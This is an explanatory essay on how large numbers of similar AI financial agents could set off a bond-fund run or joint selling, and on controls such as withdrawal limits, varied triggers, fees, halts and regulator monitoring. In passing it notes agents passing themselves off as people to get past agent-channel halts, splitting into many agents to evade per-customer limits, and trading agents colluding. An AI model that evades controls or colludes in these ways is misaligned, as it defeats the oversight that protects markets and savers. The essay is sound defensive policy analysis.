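Suppose 10,000 companies each use a treasury agent, a program that manages spare cash, and every agent has put $1 million into the same bond fund. The fund can sell $500 million of bonds a day without prices falling much. Bad news then leads all the agents to ask for their money back on the same morning. Each request moves an owner's money to that owner's bank account, as the owner has authorized, and equals only 0.2 percent of what the fund can sell in a day. A reviewer looking at each request separately would approve it, but the requests total $10 billion, or 20 days of sales.

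If the fund sold everything at once, it might get $9 billion, which is 10 percent less. It would then pay the first 9,000 companies in full and the last 1,000 nothing, so each agent is right to hurry.

| Control | What it measures | Who must run it | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate limit | Withdrawals so far that day | The fund | The fire sale |
| Staggered or varied triggers | Each agent's own exit date or threshold | The companies that build or host the agents | Agents all acting at once |
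| Price on capacity | Demand compared with what the fund can sell | The fund | The externality |
| Halt | Withdrawals compared with a danger level | The fund, or a regulator if several funds are involved | The spiral of falling prices and new withdrawals |
| Reserve or backstop | The cash that the fund might need | The fund, or a central bank | The need to sell and the reason to hurry |

### Limiting the total

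The fund can cap total withdrawals at $500 million a day. It already receives every request, so it needs no information from anyone else. But it has to decide how to divide the $500 million. If it pays in order of arrival, 500 agents are paid in full on the first day, and all 10,000 have a reason to rush. If it pays in proportion to the requests, each agent gets $50,000 and gains nothing by arriving early.

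Proportional shares encourage companies to exaggerate their requests on less extreme days. If 1,000 agents ask for $1 million each and each gets half, a company that needs $500,000 has an incentive to ask for $1 million.

The limit also works only if other funds aren't selling. If 20 such funds own the same bonds and each has a daily limit of $500 million, together they can sell $10 billion a day. The bond market can absorb only so much selling, so a safe limit would have to cover the combined sales of all 20 funds, and probably only a regulator could impose one.

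### Staggering exits and varying triggers

The agents' developers could instead assign each agent a day to leave, 500 at a time. The exits then take 20 days, and the companies that wait bear the risk that the bonds lose value in the meantime. If the bonds lose 0.1 percent a day, each company in the last group loses about $19,000, and all the companies together lose about $95 million. That is far less than the $1 billion they would lose if the fund sold everything at once. Even so, an agent assigned to day 20 would do better by leaving on day 1, so someone needs to enforce the schedule.

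The order matters even more if the fund collapses. If the remaining bonds become worthless after ten days, half of the companies will have recovered all their money and the other half will have lost everything. If every agent had instead withdrawn 5 percent of its original holding each day, each company would have recovered half of its money.

Developers who vary the agents' triggers don't need to set a timetable. Suppose each agent leaves when the fund's price has fallen by a certain percentage, and developers spread these thresholds evenly between 1 and 5 percent. Then 500 agents leave for each further fall of 0.2 percentage points, which the fund can handle if the price falls no more than that each day. But if the total fall grows from 1 percent to 3 percent in an hour, 5,000 agents leave in that hour and ask for $5 billion.

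### Charging for capacity

A fee can sort the companies by how much they need the money. Say 400 of them have wages to pay this week and would pay up to 2 percent to get their cash, while the other 9,600 are only being cautious and would pay at most 0.5 percent. With a fee of 1 percent, the 400 withdraw and the rest wait. The fund sells $400 million of bonds and can share the $4 million in fees among those who stayed, to compensate them for their risk.

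Some American money market funds for institutional investors already use a version of this. Under the rules that replaced gates in 2023, they must charge a fee when a day's net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of the fund, which is $500 million in the example.

The fee won't prevent a rush to withdraw if companies are afraid enough that others will leave. A company that expects all the others to leave has a 1 in 10 chance of losing its $1 million, so it would pay a 1 percent fee to get out. A fee that rises during the day also gives agents a reason to leave early. The fund could avoid this by collecting bids until the evening and charging every successful bidder the same price.

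Willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as need, so a rich company with a mild worry might outbid a poor one that has wages to pay. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper on markets in which AI agents trade, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget. Equal budgets would work for a new currency that agents use to share computing power, but they are harder to apply to a bond fund, whose investors already have different amounts of money.

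### Halting withdrawals

The fund could also suspend all withdrawals for a day once requests pass $1 billion. A halt is most useful if the news was false, because people at the 10,000 companies have time to check it and cancel their agents' requests. If the news was true, the agents submit the same requests the next morning, and the 400 companies with wages to pay have waited an extra day for their money. A visible threshold would also create a magnet effect, with agents rushing to withdraw as requests approach $1 billion.

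A narrower halt would stop only the agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes separate channels that keep agents' traffic apart from people's. A fund could close its agent channel for a few hours while still accepting withdrawals that a person confirms. This would slow a run without blocking companies that urgently need cash, but only if agents can't pass themselves off as people.

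### Reserves and backstops

With $1 billion of its assets in cash, the fund could pay 1,500 agents on the first day and the other 8,500 within the next 17 days. If cash earns one percentage point less than bonds, this reserve costs $10 million a year. To pay everyone on the first day, the fund would need $9.5 billion in cash, which would leave the companies little reason to use it instead of a bank.

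A central bank could lend the fund that $9.5 billion against its bonds. If the agents are sure it will, most of them have no reason to leave, and the central bank may never have to lend. But if the bonds really are bad, the public takes the loss. As with other rescues, funds that count on such loans may also take more risk.

### Varying the selling rules or the models

Many proposals for making agents less alike start with the models they run on. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated AI agents that manage shares for households. The results suggest that the rules around the models can matter more than the models themselves.

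On each trading day, an agent reads market data, forms a view on which shares to hold, checks the client's risk and trades. Agents built on the same AI model share part of their view. The risk check is automatic, and many agents have rules that force them to sell. Half of them follow a volatility target, which cuts a client's shareholdings when prices swing too widely. Thirty percent follow a drawdown rule, which halves the shareholdings when the client's portfolio is more than 15 percent below its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price moves, so the agents trade more on those days.

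The market consists of the stocks of 20 large American companies. Their daily returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022, cut into blocks and reshuffled. The agents' trades then move prices in proportion to the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling, so an imbalance four times as large moves prices twice as far. This effect gradually fades.

In the standard case, agents manage 5 percent of the market. The providers' shares match worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent. Kohli took the agreement between different models, 0.48, from the trading experiments by Ross and colleagues. With very many clients, the agents' views vary together as much as those of this number of independent investors:

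1 / ((1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H))

Here h is the share of the variation in views that is specific to each client (0.4), c is the agreement between models (0.48), and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares (0.66). The result is 2.0. Spreading the clients over very many small providers would bring H close to zero but raise the result only to 3.5.

Kohli measured joint selling by how far the agents' own trades push down the share index over five days, using the loss that is exceeded only 1 percent of the time. This loss was about 1.4 percent in the standard case, 0.6 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, and 2.2 percent when they managed 15 percent. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a conventional automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client only once a month.

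| Change to the standard case | Effect on the loss from joint selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers | None |
| Much more personal views (h of 0.8) | 6% larger |
| Large random differences added to agents' views | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different settings for agents' selling rules | 52% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' total trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
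| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

Diversifying views did not help because agents acting on their views mostly move money between shares. They sell shares in one company to buy shares in another, so a shared view crowds clients into the same companies but causes little selling of the market as a whole. The selling rules, by contrast, make agents sell everything at once.

The last three changes together had no measurable cost for clients, and they reduced the loss by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. Adding random differences to the agents' views could cost clients more than 2 percent a year, mostly because the agents traded much more. The cap restricted trading on 14.6 percent of days when used alone, but on only 0.7 percent once the agents' rules varied and they sold more slowly.

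The most effective change depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility target, giving the agents different settings cut the loss by 65 percent, and slowing their trading cut it by 19 percent. When every agent had a drawdown rule, slower trading cut the loss by 34 percent, but different settings had no clear effect. The drawdown rules already triggered at different times, because clients with different mixes of shares and cash don't reach a 15 percent loss together.

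A model's errors did more harm when most agents relied on that model. Kohli gave some agents falsely pessimistic news for five days. The index fell by about 1.05 percent when this affected only the provider with 80 percent of the agents, and by 0.19 percent when it affected only one of ten equal providers.

The treasury agents are closer to this second experiment, because agents that share the view that the fund is unsafe take money out without putting any back. If 80 percent of them run on a model that misreads the news, 8,000 leave together. If they were split equally among ten providers and one provider's model misread the news, 1,000 would leave, still twice what the fund can handle in a day. Kohli's finding that a mix of models doesn't help therefore applies to agents that move money between shares, but it may not hold for runs.

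Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. With the three changes, they deepened it by 2.5 points, but the margin of error on that figure is larger than 2.5 points. In the 2008 crash, the agents made the low slightly shallower because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached bottom.

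The simulated agents follow equations and are not language models. There is no data yet on how real agents trade at this scale, and the model leaves out traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the standard case gives 1.4 percent in one set of runs and almost 2 percent in another. The comparisons between controls are more reliable, because Kohli tested each control with the same clients and market history.

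### Measuring correlation from a total

A regulator who wants to know how alike agents act would seem to need every client's trades. Kohli proves that a daily total is enough. Each platform first rescales every agent's trades so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then adds them up. If S is the total for N agents and r is the average correlation between two of them, then

average of S² = N + N × (N − 1) × r

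For 10,000 agents that act independently, S is typically about 100. If their correlation is 0.3, S is about 5,500. A regulator who sees only S for a few hundred days can easily tell the two cases apart.

The platforms don't have to reveal their own totals either. Each pair of platforms can agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts from its own. These numbers hide each platform's total but cancel out when the regulator adds all the results together. The platforms also add a little noise, so that nobody can work out from the final sum whether a particular client traded.

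With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting that Kohli tried, the noise changed the estimated number of independent decision-makers by only 0.2 percent. A trading cap is more sensitive to the noise because it reacts to a single day's figure. At the same setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23 percent of days with 100,000 clients, but on no extra days with a million. The 10,000 treasury agents would probably be too few for such a cap, but their fund doesn't need one because it can count its own withdrawals.

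Kohli also built a warning index from the size of the agents' total trading, market volatility and an estimate of price impact. In 240 simulated economies with different settings, the index for the first half of a period explained 56 percent of the variation in the loss from joint selling in the second half. The concentration of model providers explained none of it. This suggests that regulators should watch what agents do together as well as which models they use. However, Kohli based both the index and the economies on the same equations, which a real market may not follow.

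### Whether monitoring can prevent irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, give nearly the opposite advice in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They argue that monitoring cannot lower the risk of irreversible, system-wide events, and that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single AI model before anything goes wrong. EconoTimes reports that Barr has a similar concern about traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data.

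In a simple version of the argument, irreversible accidents happen at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year. The chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. If λ is 0.01, the chance over ten years is about 9.5 percent. Monitoring doesn't appear in the formula, so the only way to reduce the chance is to lower λ. Halving λ lowers the chance to about 4.9 percent.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that review can't intercept the irreversible action. This holds for a secret that an agent has already published, or a trade that finishes before any check can run, but not for the treasury agents, since a fund that receives requests in the morning and pays in the evening can refuse them before it pays. Operators can often make time for review by adding a delay. Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, systems for undoing what an agent has done.

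The second assumption, which Nagaraj and Lee call "commit-exogeneity", is that controls do not change the chance of eventual disaster. This could be true of a single, unforeseeable catastrophic act, but it is much less plausible for harm that accumulates. The fund gets into trouble because of the total it has to pay, so a limit that takes effect after the first $500 million changes the chance of failure.

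The scope of Nagaraj and Lee's thesis also depends on what counts as structural prevention. A withdrawal limit operates while the agents are running, but the fund builds it into its payment system long before a crisis. If such a limit counts as structural, the thesis is compatible with most of the controls in the example and rules out only alarms that sound after the damage is done.

Nagaraj and Lee's main remedy, relying less on one model, also has limits. Kohli calculates that even perfect diversity among providers would only raise the agents from the equivalent of 2.0 independent investors to 3.5. In Kohli's results, spreading clients over ten providers cut the damage from a faulty or hijacked model by more than four fifths, which supports Nagaraj and Lee's advice. But the results contradict that advice for agents that sell together because they have similar risk rules. Nagaraj and Lee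 describe their numbers as illustrative and leave it to others to fit their model to real data.

### Who can see the total and who may stop it

The fund can run most of the controls in the example because every request goes through it. When the danger spreads across many funds, no single party is in that position.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its own models, often without knowing which fund they concern | Refuse service, which also stops unrelated work |
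| Treasury platform | The plans of its own clients' agents | Stagger exits or vary triggers |
| Fund | Withdrawals from itself | Limit, charge for or suspend withdrawals, where its rules allow |
| Payment network | Payments from many funds, after each fund has agreed to pay | Delay or cap payments, where its rules allow |
| Regulator | Reports from many funds, often days or weeks late | Set common rules and, where the law allows, order a halt |

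A model provider might be the first to notice that 8,000 agents are about to leave the same fund. But its customers haven't asked it to protect the bond market, and cutting off the agents would also stop them from paying wages. A payment network sees the transfers only after each fund has agreed to pay, by which time the bond sales may have begun. A regulator has the clearest authority to act but usually the oldest information. The daily totals that Kohli proposes would help the regulator most, because they would give it a current figure.

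Someone also has to be responsible for watching that figure. When several people could deal with a problem, each may leave it to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The same could happen if the platforms, the fund and the regulator could all see the daily total.

The 10,000 companies may know nothing about one another, so they can't easily agree on who should keep watch. A law or the fund's own rules would have to name a person or institution to do it. Unless whoever is named also has the daily total and the power to act on it, the appointment would change little.

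### What officials and researchers propose

Central banks have started to ask for such controls. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said the question is now not only whether each firm uses its models well, but also whether the system can observe and contain what the models do. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, and said it was unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action.

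Breeden also asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. A treasury agent with such a goal might protect the bond market by waiting its turn. But its owner would bear the risk of waiting and might switch to an agent without that goal. As with self-restraint in the pool example, this works only if almost every agent has the same instruction.

In November, the Bank of England reported that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". The remedies in the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) are access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, mostly within each firm. These defend well against agents that depart from their instructions, but the treasury agents follow theirs. According to Business Quarter, the committee recognizes that faster movements of deposits could cause trouble even when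 every system works as intended. The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, and it thinks firms still make limited use of agents in the most important financial functions.

The committee also acknowledges that Britain's rules for critical suppliers would only partly address the risks from advanced AI. From March 18, 2027, firms will have to report which outside suppliers they depend on. This will help regulators find out how many firms rely on the same provider, but not what those firms' agents are about to do. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that committee member Jonathan Hall has warned that trading agents could collude, make prices swing more and threaten liquidity.

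The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, is further from system-level controls. Its June 2026 consultation report warned that autonomous AI could amplify risks to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). But the report's 12 recommended practices cover areas such as board oversight, risk assessment, choice of models, data and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). An institution applies each of these to its own AI, so the practices are microprudential. The run in the example could still happen if the fund manager and all 10,000 companies followed them.

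The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the Board's advice on human oversight as a response to the limits of human review at scale. An AI monitor can check far more actions than a person, but if it judges them one at a time, it also misses harm that arises from many agents' combined actions. Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, reports that the Board published the final version on October 16, again with 12 practices.

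Several of the controls require knowing who each agent acts for. If a fund lets each customer withdraw up to $50,000 a day, a company could send 20 agents under different names and withdraw $1 million. Chan and colleagues therefore propose IDs for agents and ways to link each agent to the person or company behind it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans rules on agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Identifying agents doesn't by itself limit their combined activity, but fair limits are hard to enforce without it.

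*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides failures in groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It lists seven risk factors, including network effects and destabilizing dynamics. A developer who tests one agent at a time would miss both of these in the treasury run, where the agents share a fund and each withdrawal gives the others a stronger reason to withdraw.

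Tomašev and colleagues ask how closely an economy of agents should be connected to the human one. They expect the boundary between the two to be highly permeable unless someone designs it otherwise, so a crash among agents could quickly reach people's savings. With a less permeable boundary, agents might bid for computing time in a currency they can't exchange for dollars. But a treasury agent has to move real money to be useful, so isolation suits experiments better than cash management.

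### Objections to system-level control

Privacy is a serious objection to any plan that would put every company's trades in one database. It is a weaker objection to the controls in the example, because the fund already knows about its own withdrawals, varied triggers require no shared data, and Kohli's method gives a regulator only a total. However, Kohli assumes that the platforms follow the protocol and don't collude with whoever adds up the figures.

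If rival platforms agree to stagger their clients' sales, a competition authority might treat the agreement as a cartel, even if its purpose is to prevent a crash. Varied triggers largely avoid this, because each platform can spread its own clients' thresholds without telling the others. Where a shared schedule is unavoidable, it is safer for the fund or a regulator to set it than for competitors to negotiate it.

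Whoever can stop 10,000 companies' payments could also abuse that power, for instance to block a rival or a government's critics. A published rule that applies to everyone and expires after a few hours limits the danger. Giving the regulator only a total also helps, because the regulator can still slow down all the agents but can't use the total to pick out one company. These measures don't protect against a mistake in the control itself, like the misapplied limit that delayed new jobs for all users of GitHub's coding agent.

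False alarms may be the biggest problem in practice. Suppose a real run happens once in ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, and an alarm wrongly goes off on 1 percent of normal days. The fund then has about 25 false alarms for every real run. If each one suspends withdrawals, companies will soon take their money elsewhere. The first response should therefore be mild, such as a small fee or a delay until the evening, and a full halt should require a much higher threshold. Tight controls also disrupt trading on ordinary days. The strictest trading cap Kohli tested cut the loss from joint selling by 59 percent but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

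Even good controls can push activity elsewhere. A platform that lets its clients leave on the first day is more attractive than one that makes them wait, so staggered exits will survive competition only if every platform must use them. Even then, companies could move to a fund in another country. Controls on the scarce resource are harder to escape, because anyone selling the same bonds needs the same buyers. If agents choose other assets instead, regulators have to notice the move and work out how much selling the new market can absorb before the agents all try to leave it.
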